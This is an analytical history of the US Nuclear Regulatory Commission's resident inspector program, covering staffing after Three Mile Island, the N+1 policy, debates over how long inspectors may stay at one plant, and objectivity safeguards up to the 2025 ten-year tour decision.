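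A resident inspector was less likely than a regional one to hear of an earlier warning from another plant. In September 1977 a relief valve stuck open at Davis-Besse in Ohio, which, like Three Mile Island, had a Babcock & Wilcox reactor, and the operators also cut back the emergency water. The reactor was at low power and suffered no damage. James Creswell, a region-based inspector in the NRC's Chicago office, pressed the agency to take the problem seriously and raised it with two Commissioners days before the Three Mile Island accident. Creswell was not tied to one site, so he could follow the problem beyond Davis-Besse, which supports keeping regional inspectors alongside residents.

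A resident could have done less once the accident had begun. The operators stopped the leak at 6:22 a.m., after a supervisor who had just arrived for work thought of closing the backup valve. A newcomer could evidently see what the night crew had missed, but the supervisor was trained and had authority over the controls. A resident had no such authority, and the NRC did not expect residents to have a senior operator's training. A resident could, however, have alerted the NRC sooner. If the company had telephoned her at home at 4:30, she might have been reporting from the control room by 5:30, two hours before the regional office knew of any trouble. The earlier warning would have helped the NRC only if somebody at the other end of the line could interpret readings that the operators had failed to understand.

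Greher and colleagues give three examples of residents responding quickly to an incident. In one, a company telephoned a resident late at night after its reactor shut down unexpectedly, and he returned to the plant and told headquarters that there was no serious problem. In another, a resident came back early in the morning after a minor release of radioactivity and spent several hours supplying the NRC with information. They do not give the time of the third, a spill from a truck.

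These cases also count against the 1977 argument that a night inspector would have little to watch, because breakdowns can happen outside the weekday hours when maintenance and testing are scheduled. The other very serious American reactor accident of the 1970s, the 1975 fire at Browns Ferry in Alabama, began on a Saturday during ordinary work, when a worker used a candle to look for air leaks around electrical cables. Two accidents and a few anecdotes that the NRC picked for another purpose cannot show how often important events happen outside weekday day shifts, but they show that an inspector who works only those shifts can miss some.

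The NRC responded by improving its telephone communication with plants rather than by putting inspectors on every shift. From April to July 1979 each regional office and the operations center in Maryland kept a 24-hour watch, and the agency installed direct lines from the center to every operating plant. From August a duty officer at the center took all calls that came to the regions outside office hours, so companies would no longer reach an answering service.

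### The inquiries and the Action Plan

President Carter appointed the 12-member President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island, chaired by the mathematician John Kemeny. It reported in October 1979 that the NRC was so preoccupied with licensing new plants that it had not given primary consideration to overall safety. The commission noted that earlier studies had severely criticized the agency's inspection office. Inspectors often failed to make independent evaluations, and their manual was so long that many did not understand it. The commission also thought that the NRC had so many regulations that companies concentrated on meeting them instead of looking for dangers.

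These criticisms applied to inspection in early 1979, when most plants had only visiting inspectors from a regional office. Volgenau's staff had similarly reported two years earlier that inspectors spent most of their time at plants on records and interviews. The criticisms support the case for more direct observation but do not show whether resident inspectors provided it.

The NRC also commissioned its own inquiry, led by the lawyer Mitchell Rogovin. The inquiry's January 1980 report concluded that the main weaknesses in reactor safety were in management, not equipment. This was awkward for the inspection program because residents saw every day how a company was run, but the NRC had assigned the job of appraising management to special teams that had barely started work.

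Within the NRC, Stello set up a group in July 1979 to find lessons for his inspection office. Most of its members came from the agency's regional offices, and several had worked at Three Mile Island after the accident, so they knew the work from experience but were reviewing their own colleagues.

The agency gathered the recommendations into the TMI Action Plan of May 1980. The NRC's *Task I.B.2* describes four of the plan's inspection items and how the agency carried them out. Item I.B.2.1 rewrote the inspection program so that inspectors would observe more and write less. Among other things, they were to verify independently that the valves and switches of safety systems were in the right position, a check that could have caught the closed feedwater valves. They were also to watch routine maintenance for errors such as the wrong lubricant, and to look inside instrument racks for unauthorized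 wiring.

Under Item I.B.2.2, the NRC was to recruit, train and assign enough resident inspectors to have at least one at each site and more at sites with several reactors. It was also to place residents at construction sites with a reactor at least 15 percent complete. The remaining items set up regional boards to evaluate each company every year, under a review group at headquarters. These evaluations became the Systematic Assessment of Licensee Performance (SALP), whose grades the NRC later used in deciding how many residents a site needed.

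The resident program began in 1977, and the Commissioners approved its expansion ten months before the Action Plan.

### From 20 sites to all of them

In July 1979 Stello's office recommended one resident for every reactor, plus another to take charge of the site. Later that month the Commissioners approved somewhat fewer. Sites with one or two reactors would have a senior resident and one other, and sites with three would have a senior resident and two others. The number of residents planned for September 30, 1980, the end of the fiscal year, rose from 76 to 157, including seven for Three Mile Island, 128 for other operating sites, 20 for construction sites and two for fuel factories.

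| Date | Goal | Residents on site |
|---|---|---|
| September 30, 1978 | 22 | 8 |
| December 31, 1978 | – | 18 |
| September 30, 1979 | 49 | 40 |
| November 30, 1979 | – | 57 |
| December 31, 1979 | – | 60 |
| September 15, 1980 | 157 by the end of the month | 136, including 10 "equivalents" |

Most of the 20 residents often credited to 1978 were thus people the NRC had assigned but not yet moved. The "equivalents" of 1980 appear to have been inspectors who covered a site until a permanent resident arrived.

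Adding a second resident also addressed a complaint from Congress. In its report on the NRC's fiscal 1979 authorization bill, the House commerce committee had warned that an inspector stationed at a plant might grow too familiar with the company, and it doubted that one person could know enough to oversee a whole nuclear plant. The committee asked for an account of the program by January 1980, and the NRC delivered one in March. Greher and colleagues wrote that having at least one NRC colleague present was the best protection against losing objectivity, and told Congress that the expanded program required at least two residents at every operating site.

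Five months later the NRC lowered that standard. Greher's site-by-site list of September 1980 cites guidance from August under which at least ten single-reactor sites needed only a senior resident. They included Yankee Rowe in Massachusetts, Big Rock Point in Michigan and La Crosse in Wisconsin, among the country's smallest reactors. The three-reactor sites at Browns Ferry, Oconee and Dresden were to have two residents instead of three. Greher counted eight residents already in place as "in surplus". The memorandum does not explain the change, but the NRC was then short of people to send.

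Late funding and the Three Mile Island accident slowed the staffing. The program received its money only in July 1978, which left less than three months to move 22 people before the first deadline. Then the NRC used inspectors for the accident response whom it had meant to send elsewhere. All five regions supplied staff for Three Mile Island, special teams visited other plants with pressurized water reactors, and the regions canceled or postponed some routine inspections.

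Most senior residents still came from the regional offices, and each transfer left a region with one fewer experienced inspector. The junior posts went largely to new recruits from utilities and the Navy. Training took longer than hiring, up to 12 months for the junior posts, and the NRC sent many of the recruits straight to a site and trained them there.

Moving was also expensive for the inspectors. The government often paid them less than it cost to sell one house and buy another, and it did not reimburse longer commutes. A resident might turn down a promotion before the end of his tour because he could not afford to move again so soon. Greher counted about five senior residents lost to promotion or turnover since the program began. Two more were leaving that week, and another was on loan to Spain.

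By mid-September 1980, only two of the 81 planned sites had no resident inspector: Cooper in Nebraska, and River Bend in Louisiana, which was still under construction. The NRC reported that staffing had reached 94 percent of the target by that December. It considered this about the highest level it could maintain, since some posts would always be empty while it looked for replacements. The percentage is hard to convert to a number of inspectors because the August guidance had changed the staffing requirement at some sites. Every reactor site had at least one resident by 1981, according to the NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Survey of NRC's Support Provided to Resident Inspectors* (2014).

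### What the first residents achieved

Greher and colleagues compared how resident and regional inspectors divided their working time. The figures for residents cover October 1978 to June 1979 and exclude overtime. Neither group's figures include leave.

| Activity | Regional inspectors (%) | Residents (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Routine inspection | 21.4 | 48.8 |
| Investigating events | 7.4 | 4.6 |
| Writing up inspections and enforcement | 25.5 | 16.0 |
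| Supporting managers and other NRC offices | 12.5 | 19.2 |
| Travel | 10.5 | 3.8 |
| Other | 22.6 | 7.6 |

On these figures, a resident spent about 53 percent of his time inspecting, compared with 29 percent for a regional inspector. This was a real gain but well short of the eightfold rise in direct observation that Volgenau had forecast, and the inspection time still included reading documents. The NRC had at first kept its existing procedures and only asked for larger samples. Some regions wanted the resident to complete all the procedures alone, which proved extremely difficult. Many residents told the agency they would rather look into areas they knew to be weak. In early 1980 the NRC was rewriting the procedures to divide the work between residents and regional staff.

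Teknekron Research, a contractor, interviewed residents, NRC managers and company employees for the report. The companies were enthusiastic about the residents and found it easier to discuss technical problems with them than with the regional office, but would not say that residents made their plants safer. This makes their praise more believable, because people trying to please their regulator would probably have said that too. It also leaves open whether the companies liked having residents because they improved safety or because they were convenient.

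In November 1979 GAO published its review under the question "Is It Working?" Fewer than 60 residents were in place, so GAO judged the program's design more than its results. It described the plan to expand to one resident per reactor and another for each site, which would bring the number to 174 by the end of fiscal 1981. It concluded that resident and regional inspectors working together would make inspection more effective, and it expected the larger program to let the NRC compare reactors and companies and adjust its inspections accordingly.

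### One more resident than reactors

In 1988 the NRC returned to the formula that Stello's office had proposed in 1979. Under the N+1 policy, a site with N reactors would have N+1 residents. Sites with one reactor already had two, so the change added a third resident at sites with two reactors and a fourth at sites with three. *N+1 Resident Inspector Staffing Policy* (Travers, 1999), a SECY paper from the NRC's executive director for operations, traces the policy to the agency's worries about safety at the time. The extra inspector was meant to follow up problems specific to the site, not to do the minimum inspections that every plant received. The added position also made it easier to cover for inspectors who were on leave, in training or helping at another plant.

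The NRC began to make exceptions in the early 1990s. A site could do without the extra resident for two years if it had the top SALP grade in at least three areas, including plant operations, and the lowest grade in none. The regional administrator also considered how experienced the residents were and how close the site was to others. The NRC could withdraw the exemption if the plant's performance slipped, and did so seven times between 1993 and 1999.

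Travers proposed dropping the extra resident at the 34 sites with more than one reactor. Sites with two reactors would have two residents, and sites with three would have three. The 33 sites with a single reactor would keep two, partly so that each inspector had a knowledgeable colleague to discuss problems with. No resident would have to move until the staff had reported on regional staffing in June 2001, but the NRC would stop filling the extra posts as they fell vacant.

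His main argument was that reactors had become much safer. The paper gives yearly industry averages, some of which appear below. A scram is a sudden reactor shutdown.

| Industry average | 1985 | 1988 | 1998 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic scrams | 5.28 | 2.26 | 0.49 |
| Safety system actuations | 2.74 | 1.23 | 0.32 |
| Significant events | 2.38 | 0.88 | 0.04 |
| Safety system failures | – | 3.33 | 2.52 |
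| Forced outage rate (%) | 11.0 | 7.95 | 9.65 |

The improvement in the first three rows is large, but scrams had already fallen by more than half in the three years before the N+1 policy. The policy was therefore not the only cause, and the figures cannot show whether it contributed at all. If the additional residents had helped to bring the numbers down, the improvement was a poor reason to remove them, but Travers did not address that possibility. Failures of safety systems, the kind of hidden fault that inspectors are supposed to look for, had fallen much less than scrams.

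The other arguments concerned management. The NRC's budget for regional reactor work was set to fall from 425 full-time positions in 1998 to 386 in 2001. Because the policy protected the residents from cuts, the regions had cut their traveling specialists instead. They were also sending residents from good plants to inspect worse ones. Travers wanted to base more inspectors in the regional offices, where managers could send them wherever they were needed.

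Moving inspectors to the regions would also shift part of their cost onto the annual fees that companies paid for every reactor. The NRC billed each company for all of its residents' time except leave, but billed it for regional inspectors only for the hours they spent directly on its inspections.

### The vote

The NRC's *Commission Voting Record* (2000) shows that three of the five Commissioners approved the proposal, one rejected it and one split her vote.

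Nils Diaz approved without comment. Jeffrey Merrifield, who gave the longest defense, argued that the conditions behind the 1988 policy no longer existed, that the policy "handcuffed" regional administrators, and that an unneeded inspector could do harm by distracting a company from more important risks. He had worried that a decision would prejudge the trial of the Reactor Oversight Process, then under way at nine plants, until the regional administrators persuaded him otherwise. The trial was measuring how many hours of inspection a site needed, and the result did not depend on whether resident or visiting inspectors worked those hours. He also said the NRC had promised Congress two residents at every site, a promise the proposal kept.

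Richard Meserve, the chairman, approved the change as an interim measure. He pointed out that the policy was not really in force. Thirteen sites were already without their extra resident because of exemptions or vacancies, more than a third of those with several reactors. He thought it would also be unfair to move an inspector and her household to a site for a seven-year assignment when the NRC might abolish the post in 18 months. He set four conditions:

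- The change must not reduce the NRC's total inspection resources.
- No resident would have to move against her will.
- Regional administrators could add residents where they saw a need.
- No site would have fewer than two.

Greta Dicus would not change the policy without better evidence, but she let the extra posts lapse in the meantime. She wanted the staff to work out its needs from real data, including the time inspectors spend on training, leave and travel, rather than from the budget figures in Travers's paper.

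Edward McGaffigan voted against relaxing the N+1 policy. He thought it premature while the ROP was still being tested, and he saw no sign that the NRC had stopped the decline in its residents' experience. By the agency's latest count, the median resident had been qualified for only 0.6 years. Company managers had told him that they were training the NRC's inspectors instead of being inspected by peers. Even under N+1, North Anna and Palo Verde had gone through periods with one fewer resident than reactors. If the Commission did relax the policy, he wanted a "hard N", under which any shortfall of more than a week would be unacceptable, and perhaps a weekly or monthly report on every site that fell below N.

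A rough calculation supports his concern. Volgenau's staff had expected a resident to be on site for 1,560 hours a year, or 75 percent of a 2,080-hour working year. If absences fell at random, two residents would both be present on about 56 percent of working days. With three residents, at least two would be present on about 84 percent. Managers can arrange leave so that one resident is always there, but they cannot keep two inspectors at a two-reactor site every day if only two are assigned to it.

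The Commission accepted the proposal on January 11, 2000, and added the Commissioners' comments to its instructions to the staff. The rule Travers proposed is still in force, and it matches the staffing that the Commissioners approved in July 1979.

### Finding and supporting residents

In October 2013 the NRC had about 148 residents at 67 nuclear facilities, or a little over two per facility. In March of that year, the Inspector General's office invited 144 residents to take a survey about the support they received from the rest of the agency, and 79 (55 percent) replied.

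Of the residents who replied, 51 percent agreed that they received timely, high-quality technical help with regulatory questions, 53 percent that the regions and headquarters coordinated well, 53 percent that they could find the right person at headquarters, and 60 percent that the inspection guidance was clear. The Inspector General's office concluded that support was generally sufficient, which is a generous reading. Only about 40 of the 144 residents had said that they got good technical help in time, and the views of the 65 who did not reply are unknown.

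In written comments, residents complained of computers that nobody had upgraded in five years and of technicians who tried to diagnose faults from hundreds of miles away. One wrote that anything requiring the region and headquarters to work together "takes forever and often involves miscommunication". Another said that the formal process for asking headquarters a technical question took too long, a delay that could affect safety if a resident is waiting to learn whether equipment meets its requirements.

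Some complaints dated back to the start of the program. In 1980 most sites with clerical help had it for 8 or 12 hours a week, and Greher and colleagues thought residents' office time would be better spent on inspection. In 2013 a resident wrote that the administrative load would shrink if office assistants worked more than ten hours a week. Residents were also still unhappy about the terms for relocating.

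The Inspector General's office traced these problems to the lack of a formal channel for residents to tell the agency what they needed. A resident who wanted help had to know whom to call, and getting it often depended on the resident's experience and persistence. The office recommended that the NRC create such a channel and make clear which managers were responsible for supporting residents.

Support for residents affects recruitment, because the job competes with others in the agency that don't require a move. In 1999 McGaffigan argued for higher grades for residents, including a new rank of "super" senior resident, and welcomed the recent restoration of their full pay supplement for living costs. The agency now maintains a Resident Inspector Development Pool, a group of employees preparing for the post. Its managers record where each recruit came from, their progress toward qualification,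 and whether they became a resident or left.

### Counting vacancies

Since 2019 the NRC has had a manual appendix on how to track the health of the program. Under the current version, *Resident Inspector Retention and Recruitment Program Monitoring and Assessment* (2024), the regions report at least once a year on every resident who left, why they left, and when a permanent successor arrived. The days between the departure and the successor's arrival are called the "permanent gap", even if a temporary inspector covered the post throughout.

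Headquarters adds up the gap days and divides them by the days that full staffing would have provided. If one of a site's two residents leaves on March 1 and her successor arrives on July 1, the gap is 122 days out of 730 for the year, or about 17 percent. Those days count as a gap even if a qualified stand-in covers them, so the regions also record how many temporary staff they used. The measure does not include days when a permanent resident is on leave, in training or inspecting another plant, which made up much of the shortfall that worried McGaffigan.

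The regions also report how many qualified people applied when they first advertised a post, how often they had to advertise again, and how often they had to offer a larger relocation or retention bonus. Those figures can reveal recruiting problems earlier than vacancies do, because a post with one qualified applicant can be filled but gives the agency no choice of candidates. On December 31 each year, the regions record how long every resident has been at the current site, in the resident program and at the NRC, along with any earlier experience in the industry or the Navy.

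Residents who leave the program can choose to fill in an anonymous survey about why they left. The reasons listed include pay, a long commute, a stressful workplace, childcare, and the view that managers put the industry's interests ahead of adequate safety. The NRC does not make public the spreadsheets in which it keeps the other data. The Commission receives a summary every three years, as part of the staff's assessment of its own oversight process.

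## How long an inspector may stay at one plant

The NRC creates some of its own vacancies by limiting how many years a resident inspector may stay at one plant. It has changed the maximum length of this stay, called a tour, five times since the program began. Callan traces the changes up to 1997.

| From | Longest tour | Main reasons |
|---|---|---|
| 1978 | 3 years | To protect objectivity |
| 1981 | 5 years | The NRC had seen no problem with objectivity, and moves were expensive for residents |
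| 1984 | No fixed limit | Forced moves might drive out experienced inspectors |
| 1988 | 5 years | Objectivity, a fresh look at each plant, and experienced staff for other offices |
| 1997–98 | 7 years | To save money on moves |
| 2025 | 10 years | Difficulty filling resident posts |

### What long service teaches and what it may dull

American plants do not share a standard design, and each company writes its own operating procedures, so an inspector has a lot to learn at every new site. In 1983 GAO interviewed 21 residents, who generally said they had needed one to two years to feel comfortable at their plants. Some added that after a couple of years the isolated faults they had noticed early on began to form patterns, which led them to deeper problems. For example, an inspector who had seen three slow valves in three years, each a minor fault, might notice that the same crew had serviced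 them all, while a newcomer would have seen only the third.

An inspector's memory of a plant matters because the NRC tells inspectors not to track or chart minor problems. The instruction is in *Oversight and Objectivity of Inspectors and Examiners at Licensee Facilities* (2025), chapter 0102 of the NRC's inspection manual. A successor can search the company's database of defects, but she has to know what to look for.

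One reason for a limit is the long-standing worry that an inspector will become friends with the plant's staff or start a feud with its managers.

The limit is also meant to counter habit. Callan wrote that a new inspector lets the agency see a plant through a fresh "set of eyes". An inspector may stop noticing a rust stain that she has walked past for four years. A transfer can prevent this, but rules about friendship cannot. Researchers have since tried to measure how familiarity affects what inspectors report.

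Both sides could be right about different stages of a tour. If an inspector takes two years to learn a plant and her judgment starts to decline in the eighth, a five-year limit would move her too soon and a ten-year limit too late. But neither GAO nor Callan estimated when the decline might begin, so neither could determine the right limit from the argument.

### GAO's case against compulsory moves

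In 1981, the NRC raised the limit to five years and began paying residents three steps above the normal federal scale. It expected that posting a second resident at many sites would reduce the risk to objectivity. It also asked Congress for permission to pay more of residents' moving costs, but House and Senate negotiators dropped the request. The White House budget office and the General Services Administration had opposed the request, partly because it favored NRC residents over other federal employees.

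Congress told the NRC to study the problem instead. In April 1983 the agency reported that the average resident would lose about $7,700 by moving, or roughly $25,000 in 2025 prices. By then the first residents had been at their sites for nearly five years. The NRC had not yet required any resident to leave, because it feared that many would resign.

GAO's November 1983 report, *NRC Needs Alternative To Mandatory Relocation For Maintaining Objectivity Of Resident Inspectors*, recommended that the NRC drop the fixed limit. Its main evidence that forced moves would drive inspectors out came from the start of the program, when the NRC reassigned experienced regional inspectors to plants. In about a year the agency lost 17 percent of its reactor operations inspectors, compared with 3.5 percent the year before. Most of those who left had received notice of a move to a plant or expected one. Training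 a replacement took 18 to 24 months.

These figures are good evidence that some inspectors will quit rather than move, but weaker evidence about residents, because residents had already agreed once to live near a plant and were earning extra pay for it. The hectic period after the Three Mile Island accident may also have added to the losses.

GAO's second argument concerned the time a resident needs to learn a plant. If that takes one to two years, a resident spends 20 to 40 percent of a five-year tour below full ability. The residents who gave that estimate stood to lose money by moving, so they had a reason to stress the value of staying. GAO had also chosen them for convenience, not at random. But even the lowest estimate from other people, six months, is a tenth of a five-year tour.

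GAO also doubted that the limit solved a real problem, since the NRC had not found loss of objectivity to be a significant one. The NRC did suspend one inspector for 30 days and bar him from inspecting a utility's plant after he accepted free tickets to an entertainment event from one of the utility's employees, but he was a regional inspector, not a resident. Canada had kept two residents at each plant for about 20 years without requiring them to move, and its regulator told GAO that it knew of no potential case of lost objectivity.

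None of this is strong evidence that residents stay objective. GAO described the NRC's ways of testing objectivity as limited, so the NRC could fail to detect a problem. The Canadian regulator had no rotated inspectors to compare with those who had not rotated.

A five-year limit would have forced out few of the earliest resident inspectors. Of the 32 inspectors the NRC assigned to plants in the program's first year, 14 had voluntarily moved to other NRC positions by 1983, six had resigned, three had retired, and nine were still at their first site. With a limit, the NRC would therefore have lost less experience than GAO feared, but the limit would also have done less to protect objectivity than the agency hoped.

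GAO wanted the NRC to encourage moves without requiring them, and to keep the power to relocate an individual when that was in the agency's interest. It pointed to measures that some regional offices already used:

- giving each resident a new supervisor every three years
- having supervisors visit plants monthly instead of quarterly
- sending residents to other plants for about two weeks at a time

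Most of the 21 residents liked the idea of temporary assignments. One said that some inspections are subjective, and that an inspector needs to see other plants to judge, for example, whether a plant is clean enough. A short visit elsewhere may also help with habit, since an inspector may return and notice a rust stain she had stopped noticing. Assigning a new supervisor helps mainly with relationships, because the supervisor takes a fresh look at the inspector but not at the plant.

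The Commission accepted the advice in January 1984 and stopped setting a fixed length for tours. Each resident's stay would depend on the agency's needs, her performance and her continued objectivity. GAO recorded both of its recommendations as implemented.

The open-ended policy lasted four years. In 1988 NRC management set five years as the desired maximum. Its stated reasons were to keep inspectors objective, to get a "fresh and vigorous look" at reactor operations, and to bring experienced inspectors back to the regional offices and headquarters. By then the government had expanded moving benefits and hired a contractor that could buy a departing inspector's house. Callan does not give these measures as a reason for the change, but they removed part of GAO's objection.

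### Seven years, to save money

Under the 1988 policy, a resident normally stayed at least three years. A deputy executive director had to approve any extension beyond five years, except a delay of a few months until summer. The NRC's headquarters project managers, who handle licensing for particular plants, had the same three-year minimum and five-year maximum. They could change plants without moving house, so the burden of rotation for residents was clearly the move itself.

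In March 1997 the Commissioners asked the staff for data on residents' experience and for a paper on how to balance objectivity against expertise. Callan replied in December that between April 1994 and November 1997, the average time junior residents had spent at their current site fell from 1.79 years to 1.36, and the average for senior residents fell from 2.33 years to 2.13. Both groups also had less total time in the program. The averages left out vacant posts, which Callan expected less experienced people to fill, so the true decline was probably larger.

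He also counted how many people had left the program.

| Fiscal year | Left the NRC | Took another NRC job | Total | Share of all residents (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1994 | 4 | 15 | 19 | 11.0 |
| 1995 | 8 | 16 | 24 | 13.5 |
| 1996 | 8 | 19 | 27 | 15.5 |
| 1997 | 17 | 22 | 39 | 22.3 |

Ten of the 17 who left the agency in 1997 were senior residents, more than in the previous three years combined, and only one of the 17 retired. Callan did not know why so many were leaving and promised a management review. Almost no one inside the agency had applied for recently advertised resident posts. The NRC had a training program to supply new residents but often sent trainees to a plant within six months of hiring them, before they had qualified.

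If every resident had served a full five-year tour, with departures spread evenly, the average resident would have been 2.5 years into the tour. The actual averages were lower, especially for junior residents, because many residents left well before the limit. A longer limit could do little to prevent those departures unless residents were leaving early because they expected to be forced to move.

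The longer tour began as a budget measure. In August 1997, four months before Callan's paper, the Commissioners approved a proposal to suspend the five-year rule for two years, which would save a projected $1.75 million in moving costs. A footnote suggested that the suspension could serve as a pilot to test whether a longer stay was appropriate. The staff turned the suspension into a seven-year limit and planned to phase it in case by case from fiscal 1998. The same budget decision cut the training program for new residents from ten staff positions to five, although Callan said the smaller program could not meet the demand.

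Callan wrote that the five-year policy "appears to have contributed" to objectivity, but gave no measurements to support this. If he was right, a longer limit would sacrifice some objectivity, and nobody had weighed that loss against the $1.75 million. The change did not quickly restore experience. McGaffigan was still complaining about residents' inexperience when the Commissioners voted on the N+1 policy in January 2000.

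### The other safeguards

The tour limit is one of several measures meant to keep inspectors objective, and most of the others depend on supervisors. The table compares three versions of the NRC's instructions: a manual chapter from the 1980s that accompanies GAO's report, the NRC's *Oversight and Objectivity of Inspectors and Examiners at Reactor Facilities* (2013), and the March 2025 edition. The 2025 edition was still current in late August 2026, according to the NRC's manual index (2026).

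| Safeguard | 1980s | 2013 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visits by the residents' direct supervisor | Every site once a quarter | One of the supervisor's sites each quarter | One of the supervisor's sites each quarter |
| Visits by the regional administrator or deputy | – | About one plant a month | Each site every two years |
| Residents' time inspecting another site | One week a year | One week a year | One week a year |
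| Written review of objectivity | Once a year | Once a year, against seven listed attributes | Part of the annual performance review |
| Tour limit in the chapter | – | Seven years | None |

Supervisors now visit less often. A branch chief who has four sites and visits one each quarter gets to each site once a year, while the 1980s rule required four visits a year to each. The NRC also wants supervisors to observe each of their inspectors at work at least once a year, if practicable, and to talk to the residents several times a week. In 2013 it also expected a supervisor to tour the containment building with a resident during each refueling shutdown, but the 2025 edition dropped this.

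During a visit, the supervisor is supposed to check whether the inspector verifies what the company tells her, presents the facts without bias, and describes the plant accurately in her reports. He tours the plant to compare its condition with her reports. The tour is the best check because it does not rely on anyone's opinion of the inspector. If he finds leaks and clutter at a plant she has praised for two years, he has a reason to doubt her judgment.

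The other checks are weaker. Supervisors also ask the company's managers how its dealings with inspectors have gone and whether there have been conflicts over findings. Managers will complain about an inspector who treats them unfairly but have no reason to complain about one who is too lenient, so their answers can reveal antagonism much more easily than partiality.

Under the 1980s chapter, supervisors were supposed to look for unexplained changes in the number or severity of violations an inspector found when the company's performance had not changed. But a supervisor in a distant office learned about that performance largely from the resident. If the resident gradually became more lenient, the plant would have appeared to improve, which would have seemed to explain the drop in violations. If nobody who took part in the company's periodic performance review mentioned the resident's objectivity,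 the NRC also counted that as a sign that the resident was still objective.

The required week at another site guards against habit as well as close relationships with plant staff, although the assignments GAO described lasted two weeks. A resident can meet the requirement by joining a team inspection elsewhere or visiting the site where she is the designated substitute.

### Friends, gifts and jobs

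The 2025 edition of chapter 0102 requires inspectors to keep a "professional, objective relationship" with a company's managers and staff, but it has no specific rules on friendships, meals or future jobs. An older NRC chapter on conduct, which also accompanies GAO's report, was much more specific. Inspectors could not eat out with a company's employees or go to a place of entertainment with them, even if the inspectors paid their own way. They could not accept a ride, except between buildings during an inspection when there was no reasonable alternative. They could occasionally accept a cheap TV dinner at the plant.

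The same chapter forbade inspectors to become "overly friendly" with a company's staff or to form social relationships that looked like a conflict of interest. It did not forbid existing friendships or normal social life. Such a ban would have been impractical for a family in a plant town. An inspector who could not avoid breaking a rule had to explain the circumstances to his supervisor in a memo, and the memo went into a restricted file.

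Inspectors also could not seek or negotiate a job with a company while representing the NRC to it. Today, a government-wide conflict-of-interest law similarly bars officials from taking part in matters that affect the finances of a company with which they are negotiating a job, but it does not stop them from taking the job. An inspector who hopes to work for a company has a motive to please it, so departures to industry could affect objectivity, but Callan does not say where the 17 people who left the NRC in 1997 went.

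Federal ethics standards would normally require an inspector whose husband worked for the plant's owner, for example, to tell the agency and get its permission before taking part in an inspection there.

The NRC also bans certain employees from owning shares in listed nuclear companies. In the year to March 2025, it told its Inspector General that 11 employees had reported owning prohibited securities. In the cases it had completed, the Inspector General's office found no evidence that the employees had worked substantially on matters involving those companies, and NRC ethics officials made them sell the securities. Because these employees reported themselves, the cases do not show how many others owned prohibited securities without reporting them.

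### The Inspector General's inquiry

A complaint in the mid-2020s tested the tour limit. An inspector had completed a tour as a permanent resident at one nuclear facility, spent several years as an NRC engineer on matters involving its owner, and then become a permanent resident at a neighboring facility run by the same company. The complainant argued that someone who had dealt with one company for so long could not meet the NRC's standard of objectivity.

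The case appears in the NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2025) for October 2024 to March 2025. The office did not substantiate the claim that the assignment broke the rules, because the NRC had relaxed them in 2024. Chapter 0102 still limited each tour to seven years, but a revision to the NRC's main chapter on inspecting operating plants let senior managers send an inspector back to the same plant for another tour, even without a different assignment in between. Managers were to weigh factors such as whether other qualified candidates were available and whether the plant's senior leaders had changed. The second factor makes sense because an inspector's relationships with managers matter less once those managers have left.

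The office concluded that the inspector's managers had considered these factors and made a permissible decision. It also found that one of the intervening assignments had involved dealings with the company that could have given the impression that the inspector was working on matters concerning it. It criticized the NRC for having two inconsistent sets of guidance, which could damage confidence in the agency's integrity and create the appearance of conflicts of interest. Because the inquiry was about whether managers had followed policy, it did not determine whether the inspector had become partial.

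The two chapters were compatible on a narrow reading, since an inspector could serve two tours of less than seven years each, but repeated tours would defeat the purpose of a limit. The NRC could have fixed this by barring second tours or requiring a long gap before them. Instead, it removed the seven-year maximum from chapter 0102 and kept the flexible rule in the main inspection chapter, according to the NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2025) for the following six months.

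Chapter 0102, the agency's main instructions on objectivity, no longer limits how long a resident may stay at one plant. It still includes an older sentence that sets no limit on the number of sites where a resident may serve, or on her total time in the job, as long as she performs acceptably. An inspector who read only that chapter could conclude that she may stay at one plant indefinitely.

### Ten years

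On May 21, 2025, the NRC staff sent the Commissioners SECY-25-0042, *Recommendation to Increase Resident Inspector Tour Length*, according to the agency's *Commission Papers (SECY) for 2025*. The staff recommended the paper's third option, a ten-year limit. They discussed objectivity and the efficient use of resources, and concluded that the NRC had enough safeguards to detect any loss of objectivity that longer tours might cause.

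This conclusion is hard to reconcile with how the safeguards have developed. The argument for a tour limit has always been that it works even when supervisors cannot tell that an inspector has lost objectivity. If the NRC relaxes the limit because supervisors can tell, it needs evidence that they can. Supervisors visit each site less often than the 1980s rule required, and the cases the Inspector General describes came to light through a complainant and employees who reported themselves.

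The recruiting problem seems to have been easing. In its self-assessment for 2025, the NRC reported that seven resident offices had been less than 90 percent staffed, an improvement on earlier years. An office with two residents falls below 90 percent if one post is empty for more than about 73 days of the year.

Christopher Hanson, then a Commissioner, voted for the longer limit. In *Commissioner Hanson's Comments on SECY-25-0042* (June 12, 2025), he argued that residents have to live near their plants, and that making them move at least every seven years made the posts hard to fill and keep filled. He did not mention objectivity. He also wanted the NRC to accept applicants with degrees in the general physical sciences as well as engineering.

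Hanson had left the Commission by the time it announced its decision on September 16. The decision memorandum, by the agency's secretary, Carrie Safford, went to Chairman Wright and Commissioners Crowell and Marzano. Safford (2025), in *Staff Requirements*, reported that the Commission had approved the ten-year limit, together with three measures to help recruit and keep residents:

- The NRC would consider applicants from the general physical sciences, as Hanson had suggested, and would count relevant experience however long ago they had gained it. The training and qualification requirements would stay the same.
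- A resident at the end of a tour could normally work full time from home for up to three years, to avoid an unnecessary move.
- The NRC would invest in residents' training to prepare them for later jobs in their region.

The telework measure addresses the problem GAO identified in 1983 more directly than a longer tour does, because it lets an inspector leave the plant without selling her house. Her successor can bring a fresh view while she passes on what she knows by telephone. But she also stays in the same town, possibly among friends who work at the plant, and Safford does not say whether she may still handle matters involving the plant. The NRC will also have to manage these arrangements better than its existing ones. In 2025 its Inspector General found missing telework agreements and inaccurate records across the agency.

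The ten-year limit does not cover the exceptions in the main inspection chapter, so an inspector could serve ten years at a plant, work from home nearby for three, and return for a second tour if senior managers approved. Few inspectors are likely to do this, but the decision does not rule it out.

The Commission asked the staff to assess later how the changes had affected recruitment and retention, but not how they had affected inspectors' objectivity. The effects on recruitment could appear within a year or two, because applicants can take the longer limit into account at once. Any effect on objectivity will take longer. A resident who arrived in September 2018 would have had to leave in September 2025 under the old limit, and may now stay until September 2028. No ten-year tour that began under the new rule will end before 2035.

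### How many moves each limit forces

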